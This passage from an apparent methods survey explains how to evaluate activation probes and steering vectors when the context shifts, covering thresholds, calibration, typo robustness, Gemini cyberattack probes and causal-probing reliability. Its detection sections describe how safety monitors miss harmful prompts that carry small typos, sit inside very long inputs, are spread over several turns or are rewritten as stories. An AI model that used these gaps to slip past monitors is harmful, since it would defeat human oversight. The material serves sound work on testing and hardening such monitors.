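An AUROC well below 0.5 means the direction has reversed. In the complaint example, the shortcut direction has an AUROC of 0.19 where the correlation between style and label flips. Changing the sign of the scores would turn this into 0.81, which looks like a decent probe that lost a little performance in transfer. The evaluator should still report 0.19, because nobody using the probe would know to change the sign without labels from that environment, and changing it everywhere would ruin the probe in its training environments.

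Flipping also inflates averages. A probe with AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 in two environments averages 0.5, but flipping the first raises the average to 0.8. Even when a score is unrelated to the label, the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC averages about 0.55 on a test set with 50 positives and 50 negatives. A single AUROC of 0.45 on a test set of this size is therefore no evidence of a reversal.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, scores unsupervised baselines, such as a random direction, with both signs on the evaluation set and reports the larger value. Directions fitted with labels keep their original sign. Favoring the baselines this way is defensible because they have no natural sign, but doing the same for a transferred probe would hide a sign reversal in the new context, which is a failure the evaluation is meant to find.

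### Fixed and reset thresholds

You can learn little from a probe's TPR at a fixed threshold unless you also know its FPR at that threshold. One example is the shortcut direction in the invented environment where every message is informal.

| Shortcut direction (invented) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment, threshold 0 | 90% | 10% |
| All messages informal, threshold 0 | 99% | 88% |
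| All messages informal, threshold reset to 9.2 | 41% | 10% |

Resetting the threshold in the new environment brings the probe's FPR back to 10%, and the probe then catches 41% of complaints. The direction that ignores style catches 76% at the same FPR. Before the reset, the probe seems to have improved if we look only at TPR.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended FPR when the benign data change. According to the paper, researchers often set thresholds on curated instructions, which can differ a lot from what people type into a chatbot. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests calibration transfer for a compliance probe by fitting a direction and a threshold in each of 20 domains and applying them to every other domain. The AUROC was at least 0.79 in all 380 ordered pairs. A threshold set for an FPR of 5% gave a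 median FPR of 7% in other domains, but 26–31% or higher in the worst twentieth of cases. Mean accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, so reporting only the mean would have hidden the problem.

The share of scores above a fixed threshold can rise or fall when the context changes. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of calibration scores exceeded the threshold, compared with 12.7% on chat instructions and 3.8% on answers full of numbers. When a threshold becomes too strict, users see fewer false alarms and may not notice that it is missing positives.

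Some of the error in a threshold has nothing to do with context, because the evaluator estimates it from a limited number of negatives. Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among n independent negatives. If the true FPR above that point were α, all n would fall below it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most α, we need

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 29 for an FPR of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies the first two of these limits to monitors of AI agents, and one of its test settings failed both, with only 23 independent negatives. Messages from one customer or one template are not independent, so they add less than their number suggests.

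In another setting, a threshold exceeded its 10% false-positive budget even though there were enough negatives. The 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate was 8.92% on the calibration data, but it flagged 14 of 75 test negatives (18.67%). Without a shift, a result at least this bad would occur about 0.17% of the time. Evaluators can use this kind of check to distinguish a shifted environment from an unlucky threshold.

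Resetting the threshold requires examples from the new environment that people have confirmed are negative. The evaluator should set the threshold on some of these examples and measure the FPR on others. If the AUROC has held up, as it did for most pairs of domains in the compliance study, resetting can recover much of the loss, but it can't raise an AUROC that has fallen. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on a broad test but 0.701–0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At their old thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Even with new thresholds chosen using labels from the matched pairs, their error rates were 23–33%.

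Calibration error matters to users who read a score as a probability. The usual measure sorts examples into bins by predicted probability and computes

Σ (n_b / n) |mean prediction in bin b − share of positives in bin b|

where n_b is the number of examples in the bin. For the compliance probe, this error was 0.023 within a domain and 0.156 across domains. Label shift alone can cause such an increase. If a probe is well calibrated on data with half complaints, a message with a predicted probability of 0.9 is nine times as likely to come from a complaint as from another message. Where only 1% of messages are complaints, the odds for that message are 9 × 1/99, which is a probability of about 8%. The direction is as good as before, so the evaluator should correct for the share of positives before counting the calibration error against it.

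### Typing errors in Latent Undertow

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.939 but detected only 30.4% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%. In the same study, two ways of fitting a direction had similar AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but their TPRs were 79.7% and 70.6%.

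The main experiment in *Latent Undertow* shows that a change of context has the same effect. The paper trains a linear probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. The training prompts are unaltered, but the test prompts contain ordinary typing errors. These edits change a final question mark to a full stop, add or drop a final full stop, capitalise a letter too early, and substitute a neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one. Each prompt received whichever edits fitted it, changing about 3.3 characters on average.

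| Test prompts | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9980 | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| With typing errors | 0.9925 | 96.7% | 85.4% |

At an FPR of 1%, the share of malicious prompts that the probe misses rises from 2.6% to 14.6%, even though AUROC barely drops. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose 12% of malicious prompts initially score above every benign prompt, then fall until 4% of benign prompts score higher than they do. AUROC falls by only 0.12 × 0.04, or about 0.005, but at an FPR of 1% the probe now misses all of those malicious prompts.

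Resetting the threshold does not restore the 97.4%, because the 85.4% already comes from a threshold reset to an FPR of 1% on the altered prompts. The typing errors hardly moved most scores, but the worst-affected 5% of malicious prompts lost 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, and 5% of benign prompts gained at least 0.185. Moving the threshold would have undone the damage if every score had shifted by the same amount. With these uneven shifts, a lower threshold would catch the malicious prompts whose scores fell, but it would also flag the benign prompts that now have similar scores.

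The errors seldom changed what the prompts meant. In a check on three models, a judge model found that they had interpreted the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of 594 cases, which included more heavily garbled prompts. The probe performs worse because several of the edits fall at or near the last word, just before the token that the probe uses. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43–56 degrees on average, and the effect fades to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens.

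Reading activations at other token positions removed most of the loss. A probe that averages the last 16 tokens lost 0.9 points of TPR instead of 12.0. Adding a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the message, and retraining the probe to read at the end of the suffix, cut the loss to 0.6 points, whereas training on prompts with random typing errors cut it to 3.7. Averaging was less reliable when every second word had a typo. The single-token probe then lost 6.9 points and the average of the last 16 tokens lost 4.5, but the small neural network that averages over all tokens lost 16.8. Attention and maximum probes lost just under four points. This typo rate is a stress test, and the researchers don't claim that real users type this way.

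### Transfer gaps, averages and worst cases

A transfer gap is easy to misread without the starting score, because a score that starts low can't fall far. A random direction, for example, has an AUROC of about 0.5 on every dataset and so has no gap. In *Latent Undertow*, typing errors lowered the single-token probe's TPR by an average of only 3.5 points on the seven held-out datasets with both classes, compared with 12.0 points on data like the training data. The drop was smaller because the probe's average TPR on the held-out datasets was just 38.9% without the errors, not because the probe had become more robust. TPR fell by 8.1 points on SafeGuard, where it started at 93.5%, but could hardly fall on AgentDojo, where it started at 0.5%.

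The size of the gap also depends on the metric. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on the base version of Gemma-3-1B and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of a direction fitted on the tuned model itself, and its TPR at an FPR of 1% was 17.5% instead of 75.1%. This compares the direction with a ceiling probe rather than with its own performance in the training environment, but the same lesson applies, and an evaluator should report the gap for each metric that matters in use.

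Average accuracy across environments depends on which datasets are included and how they are weighted. *Latent Undertow* weights accuracy by the number of prompts, so a dataset of 15,000 counts 600 times as much as one of 25. Only 32.4% of the prompts are malicious, so a probe that never flags anything would score 67.6%. The single-token probe scored 77.5% and the maximum probe 82.1%, but they differed much more on some individual datasets. On InjecAgent, which contains only attacks, the single-token probe caught 100% and the maximum probe 6.6%. On xLAM, a set of harmless requests to use software tools, the single-token probe correctly passed 7.3% and the maximum probe 99.9%.

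For a claim about the average new environment, the evaluator should average TPR and FPR separately, giving each environment equal weight. A claim about bad cases should use the worst score, although that score may not distinguish the methods. For example, all five probes in this comparison wrongly flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, another harmless dataset about software tools. The evaluator should therefore publish the scores for every environment along with the mean and the worst.

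### The Gemini probes: data and thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured errors on nine test sets, including some of a kind the probes had never seen. The last column gives each error's weight in the overall score.

| Test set | Same kind in training | Same kind in validation | Weight |
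|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Long harmless prompts | No | No | 50 |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | 2 |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | 2 |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | No | 5 |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No | 5 |
| Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories | No | No | 5 |

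The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made each one by surrounding a short request with public code, placing attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because each contained a short attack from the training data, leaving 436.

Even data of the same kind differs across the three splits. The short harmless prompts in training come from one Google product, and those in validation and testing come from another. Validation uses only non-coding prompts, and testing uses only coding prompts. This keeps the researchers from tuning the threshold on data just like the test data.

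They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its validation errors. Since validation covers only short harmless prompts and short attacks, this amounts to minimising

(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

so one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Attacks are very rare in real traffic, which is why false alarms on ordinary prompts get so much weight. The validation data contain no long prompts, so the threshold can't allow for any effect of length on the scores. The researchers also trained every probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

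### How the Gemini probes combine tokens

A probe that reads a whole prompt has to turn many token scores into one. The simplest design in the study averages a linear score over all n tokens:

(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j. A long prompt dilutes this average. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and every other token scores −1. Alone, the attack averages 5. Inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999.

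The attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yⱼ. It then computes

Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

where q determines how much weight a token gets and v determines its score. The probe has several such "heads", each with its own q and v, and adds up their results. Training can teach it to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights still have to compete with those of every other token. If each of the 100 attack tokens has e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of an ordinary token, they hold 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.6% in one of 900,000.

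MultiMax, a design from the study, replaces the average with a maximum:

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

where h runs over the heads. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but a longer text gives it more chances to be high by accident. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

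The researchers' preferred design computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as the score. Text outside that window can't dilute the score, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the score were simply the highest token score. An older design takes the highest value of a moving average of linear scores, without attention.

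AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, produced another design after trying about 2,500. This design uses both the highest and the lowest values over the tokens. The search used feedback from some long prompts, so the design's results on long prompts are weaker evidence of transfer than the other designs' results.

### Why both error rates matter

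| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
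| Highest attention window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

Evaluating a probe requires measuring both missed attacks and false alarms in each environment. The averaged linear probe and the 20-head MultiMax probe look similar on short prompts, so measuring both error rates only there wouldn't show how they differ on long prompts. On long prompts, the linear probe misses 99.13% of attacks, while the MultiMax probe misses none but flags 82.14% of harmless prompts. Someone who measured only missed attacks on long prompts would choose this MultiMax probe, and someone who measured only false alarms would choose the attention probe, which raises none but misses 87.88% of attacks.

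Two error rates at one threshold don't show whether a probe no longer scores attacks above harmless prompts or only needs a different threshold. The MultiMax probe's scores may rise with length for both attacks and harmless prompts, in which case a stricter threshold for long prompts would help. An AUROC computed on long prompts alone would distinguish the two cases.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. The window design performed almost as well without any long training data, but it missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns and 42.46% of those rewritten as stories. Combining it with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to the language model.

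### How the weights choose the winner

The overall test error depends on the weights as well as on the classifiers. The published figures match the formula

(50 × mean FPR on harmless prompts + 2 × mean FPR on security questions and conversations + 5 × mean miss rate) / 57

where each mean covers the test sets with that weight. The researchers first used a weight of 1 for missed attacks, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high, and they published the results for both.

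| Classifier | Error and rank, misses weighted 5 | Error and rank, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% (1st) | 1.32% (8th) |
| Highest attention window, 20 heads | 2.74% (7th) | 0.87% (1st) |
| Attention | 3.53% (9th) | 0.94% (3rd) |

With a weight of 1, the attention probe ranks third even though it misses 92.21% of long attacks. Its average miss rate across the five attack sets is 44%, but this adds only 0.83 percentage points to its overall error. The ranks changed partly because each probe received a new, stricter threshold to suit the new weights, while the prompted model answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust.

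An evaluator can derive the weights from costs instead of guessing them. If a share π of prompts are attacks, the two weights should have the ratio

weight of FPR / weight of miss rate = (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a missed attack)

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Weights of 50 and 5 then make a missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and weights of 50 and 1 make it count about 200 times as much. The evaluator should choose this ratio before seeing any test scores, and publish the error rates for each test set so that readers can apply their own weights.

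## Scoring interventions in held-out environments

Tests of interventions when the context changes, such as those in CARE, need to measure more than the average effect, because an average can hide prompts on which the intervention has the opposite of its intended effect, as well as damage to unrelated behaviour.

### Adding, removing and setting a concept

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the concept direction v to an activation h:

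h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength, and a negative α pushes against the concept. Every activation moves by the same amount, wherever it started.

Removing the concept deletes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

The new activation has a probe score of zero. Other directions may still predict the concept, so some methods repeatedly fit a new classifier and remove its direction.

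Setting the concept to a counterfactual value moves the activation just far enough to give it a chosen score c:

h′ = h + ((c − v · h) / ‖v‖²) v

To turn a complaint into a non-complaint, for example, c could be the average score of non-complaints in the training data.

The table shows all three applied to the shortcut direction (2, 3.2) from the complaint example. Each is meant to change the first coordinate, complaint, from 1 to −1 and leave the second, style, unchanged. Non-complaints in training have an average score of −7.12.

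| Intervention (invented) | Informal complaint, (1, 2) | Formal complaint, (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add −0.5v | (0, 0.4) | (0, −3.6) |
| Remove v | (−0.18, 0.11) | (1.62, −1.01) |
| Set the score to −7.12 | (−1.18, −1.49) | (0.62, −2.61) |

Setting the score works on the informal complaint, but it also makes the message formal. The formal complaint stays on the complaint side because its score was already low, so the intervention barely changes the activation. Removing v even increases the formal complaint's complaint coordinate, from 1 to 1.62. Formal complaints are rare in training but make up 90% of complaints after the correlation flips, so an intervention that looked good in training would mostly fail after the flip.

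### Making strengths comparable

Two methods may differ greatly in the strength of their effects at the same α. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small language models with difference-of-means vectors and with the weights of linear probes in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. On two of the models, the probe weights needed an α about 20 times as large for a comparable effect. An evaluator can make strengths comparable in three ways.

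One option is to rescale every direction to **the same norm** before multiplying by α. This removes arbitrary differences in scale and requires no extra data, but directions with the same norm can still have different effects. At norm 1, the direction (1, 0) moves the complaint coordinate by 1, while the shortcut direction moves it by 0.53 because it also points partly along the style coordinate.

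An evaluator can compare intervention methods at the same level of side effects by setting a limit on damage, such as a two-point loss of accuracy on unrelated questions. The evaluator raises each method's strength until it reaches the limit, then compares the effects on the target concept. The evaluator can also match the effects and compare the damage.

The most realistic of the three options is to choose the intervention strength on the training environments, like any other hyperparameter, and freeze it before the test.

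The evaluator can combine the rules by choosing the strength that has the largest effect on the training environments while keeping damage within the limit, then using that strength unchanged in the held-out environment. Both the effect and the damage measured there are then test results.

An intervention can fail in a new environment because its frozen strength, α, is wrong there, even if the direction is sound. Fan and colleagues found that as α rises, more responses contain the concept but more also fail to answer the prompt coherently, so the success rate climbs and then falls. The best range of α varied widely between concepts and less between prompts. It is therefore useful to report a second score with α reset on labelled prompts from the new environment. If resetting restores the effect, the strength was the problem. The reset score should not replace the frozen one, for the same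 reason that a reset threshold should not replace a fixed one in detection.

### Steerability, one example at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe their study as the first to analyse how steering varies from one example to the next. They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes. One answer, y₊, shows the target behaviour and the other, y₋, does not. Their score is the logit difference

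m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

For each dataset, they computed the mean difference between activations at the positive and negative answer tokens. They added this vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference as a function of strength. The slope is the steerability. If a question's logit difference is −0.5, 0.4 and 1.5 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, its steerability is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.0.

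Tan and colleagues call an example anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that steering pushes the model away from the behaviour it was meant to promote. In several datasets, nearly half of the examples were anti-steerable, even though the test and training questions came from the same dataset.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets the model was easier to steer when the positive answer was "A", in others when it was "B", and "Yes" was generally easier than "No". This happened even though the training data contained each arrangement equally often. Evaluators who use such questions should present each one in both arrangements and report the slopes separately.

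If the logit difference rises at moderate strengths and falls at high ones, the slope can be nearly zero even though a moderate strength works well. Plotting the curves makes this visible. A slope just below zero also counts as anti-steerable even if the intervention would never change an answer, so it helps to report how many answers flip in each direction.

### Shifts through system and user prompts

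Tan and colleagues changed the context by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the user's question. In one test, they fitted the vector on plain prompts and applied it to prompts where the user asked for the opposite behaviour. In another, they fitted it with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and tested it on prompts where the user discouraged it.

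They compared the transferred vector with one fitted in the new setting:

relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

where s is the steerability in setting B, and v_A and v_B are the vectors fitted in settings A and B. A value of 0.5 means that the transferred vector has half the effect of the local one, which plays the same role as a ceiling probe in detection. The ratio is unstable when the local vector hardly works, so they left out cases where its steerability was below 0.25 when relating the ratio to other measures.

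Datasets that were easy to steer without a shift were usually easy to steer with one. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would be the same if the shift had halved every dataset's steerability. Average steerability did fall under the shifts, particularly for Qwen.

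Vectors also transferred better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly, although the correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do. The shifts were also fairly narrow. The questions and answer format stayed the same, so these results provide little evidence about transfer to a new topic or to free-form replies.

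### The same mean effect from two methods

Suppose an evaluator steers a model towards answering "Yes" when asked whether a customer message is a complaint. Steering should raise the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" for every message. In this invented example, 50% of the training messages and 90% of the held-out messages are formal. The table gives the change in logit difference at steering strength 1.

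| Measure (invented) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages moved the right way in training | 95%, by 1.1 each | 65%, by 2.4 each |
| Messages moved the wrong way in training | 5%, by 0.9 each | 35%, by 1.6 each |
| **Mean change in training** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Wrong way among informal messages | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong way among formal messages | 5% | 60% |
| Wrong way in the held-out environment | 5% | 55% |
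| **Mean change in the held-out environment** | **1.0** | **0.2** |

Both means in training are 1.0 (0.95 × 1.1 − 0.05 × 0.9 and 0.65 × 2.4 − 0.35 × 1.6), so an evaluator who reported only the mean would call it a tie.

Method B's failures are concentrated among formal messages, so it fails more often when more messages are formal. Its mean effect drops to 0.45 × 2.4 − 0.55 × 1.6 = 0.2, even though the direction and the model are unchanged. Sorting the wrong-way examples by context attribute in the training environments would have revealed this risk beforehand. If the 35% had been spread evenly over both styles, the change in style alone would not have made Method B perform worse, though it would still be the less reliable choice.

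### Predicting where steering will fail

If an evaluator could predict failures from the activations, there would be less need to run every combination of prompt and strength. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for such predictors in 36 datasets of the kind that Tan and colleagues used, with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun measured unreliability as

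P(Δm < 0)

where Δm is the change in an example's logit difference when the vector is added at strength 1.

One predictor of steering success was directional agreement. The steering vector is the average, across training questions, of the difference between the activations for the positive and negative answers. Braun computed the cosine similarity between each question's difference and this average. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way in datasets where the similarities were high.

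The other predictor was how well the two classes separate along the vector:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

where the means and variances are those of the projected activations in each class. A larger d′ also went with more reliable steering.

More data of the same kind would probably not have helped with the weak datasets. For most of them, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, which produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall.

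Braun tested the predictors on new questions from the same datasets, but they can be misleading when the context changes. In the complaint example, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the shortcut direction has a higher d′ in training (2.65) than the direction that ignores style (2.0), even though the shortcut is the worse direction. After the correlation flips, the shortcut's d′ is 1.16. This looks like a weaker version of the same separation because the absolute value in the formula hides the reversed sign. An evaluator who uses d′ on labelled data from a new environment should drop the absolute value.

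*Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies single latents from sparse autoencoders rather than fitted directions. It found that geometric measures predicted steerability better than co-activation, which is how strongly a latent's activity correlates with that of other latents. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between co-activation and steerability was −0.13, and the paper concludes that co-activation is not a reliable predictor when computed on a small, task-specific set of texts.

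Fan and colleagues predict the outcome of steering on a single prompt by generating the beginning of the response. They fitted each vector on 50 positive and 50 negative texts, generated with a recipe from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They then steered towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, which gave about 1.4 million responses. A judge model labelled each response as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the response no longer addresses the prompt coherently).

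The predictor uses only the first six generated tokens of a response. It runs them through the model with and without steering and compares the activations at several layers. It also uses the steering vector's length and the steering strength. For difference-of-means vectors, its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three outcomes) was about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 unseen concepts. For probe weights, it was 0.68–0.74 on familiar concepts and 0.65–0.69 on unseen ones. The predictor caught 87–93% of oversteered responses but mistook 20–37% of successes for understeering.

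The predictor can also rank strengths. Trying up to 20 strengths in the predicted order achieved about 98% of a full search's success rate with about 11% of the generated tokens. However, this ranked search stops when the judge reports a success, so it needs a judge for every prompt. For a system that gets only one attempt, the evaluator should report how often the top-ranked strength succeeds.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

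An intervention may change the model's answer by disrupting something other than the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) therefore measures the effect on the activation itself. It uses separate classifiers, called validation probes, to estimate the value of each property before and after the intervention.

Completeness measures how fully the target concept changes. For a counterfactual intervention it is

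C = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the validation probe's distribution after the intervention, P* puts all the probability on the intended value, and δ is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities). If the probe gives the intended value a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

For removal, P* spreads the probability evenly over the k possible values, and the formula becomes

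C = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(P̂, P*)

With two values, a probe that is still 90% sure of one of them gives a completeness of only 0.2.

Selectivity measures how far another property stays the same:

S = 1 − δ(P̂ⱼ, Pⱼ)/m

where Pⱼ and P̂ⱼ are the probe's distributions for that property before and after, and m is the largest distance possible from Pⱼ. This is not the same as control-task selectivity. Suppose an intervention on complaints lowers the estimated probability that a message is informal from 0.8 to 0.24. The distance is 0.56 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.3.

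Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either is low. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 give 0.54/1.2 = 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness can be zero, which makes its reliability zero.

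Canby and colleagues tested six methods on the language model BERT. The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject, and the property to preserve was the number of another noun just before the verb. In "the boy with the keys", the subject "boy" is singular and the other noun, "keys", is plural. The table gives final-layer results for five of the methods, each at the strength that maximised its reliability.

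| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of deleting the component. The ranking also depended on the layer, which a comparison at one layer would have missed. The nonlinear methods, which follow the gradient of a small neural probe, were the most reliable in layers 1–9, and AlterRep was best in layers 10–12.

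More reliable interventions generally changed BERT's choice of verb more, but an intervention could change it a lot without being reliable. The nonlinear methods changed behaviour most at strengths above their most reliable setting, where their selectivity was much lower.

### Validation probes in a new context

Measurements of completeness and selectivity are only as accurate as the probes used to make them. Suppose the validation probe for complaints uses the shortcut direction (2, 3.2) with a threshold at zero. An intervention that changes only the style of an informal complaint moves the activation from (1, 2) to (1, −2) and lowers the probe's score from 8.4 to −4.4. The probe no longer classifies the activation as a complaint, although the complaint coordinate has not changed. An intervention that changes only the complaint coordinate moves the activation to (−1, 2), which scores 4.4,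 so the probe still classifies it as a complaint and the wrong intervention would be rated as better.

Canby and colleagues reduce this risk by training the validation probes on a subsample in which the two properties are independent. They train the intervention methods on separate data and leave its correlations in place, because users often cannot remove them. In the complaint example, 1,000 messages with 90% agreement between the properties yield a balanced set of only 200, because each of the two rare combinations has 50 messages. That may be too few to train a probe on activations with thousands of coordinates, so the evaluator may need to collect more messages with the rare combinations.

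Balancing the training source addresses a known shortcut but not other changes of context. It is safest to train the validation probes on balanced, labelled data from the held-out environment. This does not leak information as long as those labels never influence the intervention's direction, layer or strength. The evaluator should also report each validation probe's accuracy on unaltered messages from that environment, because a probe that gives the same output for every message would show a selectivity of 1 for any intervention.

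A validation probe that is accurate on ordinary messages may still misjudge altered activations, because it has never seen any. Canby and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the poor scores of removal methods. For example, every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so no natural activation shows what successfully removing that concept should look like. A very strong intervention can also produce activations unlike any natural one. Repeating the measurement with a different type of validation probe is a useful check. On BERT, linear and nonlinear validation probes ranked the methods in the same order.

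### An intervention without its own probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied these measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is far larger than BERT, and to the small model Pythia-70M. Their method, Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), does not fit a probe to find its direction. It takes a word that expresses the current value of the concept and another that expresses the intended value, such as "is" and "are". It then repeatedly updates the activation:

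h ← h + α∇ₕ(logit of intended word − logit of current word)

At the final layer, the gradient is the difference between the two words' output vectors. The table shows the results on sentences from the corpus that Canby and colleagues used.

| Method | Completeness, Llama | Selectivity, Llama | Reliability, Llama | Reliability, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.892 |
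| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.488 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.609 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.610 |

On Llama, HDMI's lead over AlterRep comes entirely from selectivity. HDMI also did well on most of the other grammatical tasks. An exception was a task about filler-gap sentences, in which a phrase such as a question word belongs to a gap later in the sentence. On that task, HDMI's reliability on Llama was 0.635, compared with 0.958 for FGSM.

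Some of the gap on Pythia may reflect weak probes rather than weak interventions. On some Pythia tasks, the probes that guide the other methods fell to about 70% accuracy, and Khorasani and colleagues gave those probes more training data to stabilise them. HDMI needs no such probe, but it does require a list of words that express the concept. That list is easy to write for grammatical number, but complaints take too many forms to list, so an evaluator would have to reduce the task to something like a choice between "Yes" and "No".

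HDMI also directly targets the words that a behavioural test would measure. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that it altered the concept rather than just the output, which makes the validation probes more important. Neither study held out a new source or topic, so supporting a claim about new contexts would require repeating the measurements with whole environments held out.

### Damage to everything else

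Selectivity covers only the properties that someone thought to measure. A broader check looks at all the words the model might produce. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, do this by pairing words that differ only in the target concept. For a shift from male to female, "father" and "mother" form a pair, while "friend" should be unaffected. They add up the probability within each pair and compare the result before and after steering with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

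Σ P(z) log (P(z)/Q(z))

where z runs over the pairs and the unpaired words, P is the distribution before steering and Q the one after.

| Next word after "He is my" (invented) | Before | Clean steering | Leaky steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| mother | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Share of "mother" within the pair | 17% | 83% | 83% |
| Off-target divergence | – | 0 | 0.19 |

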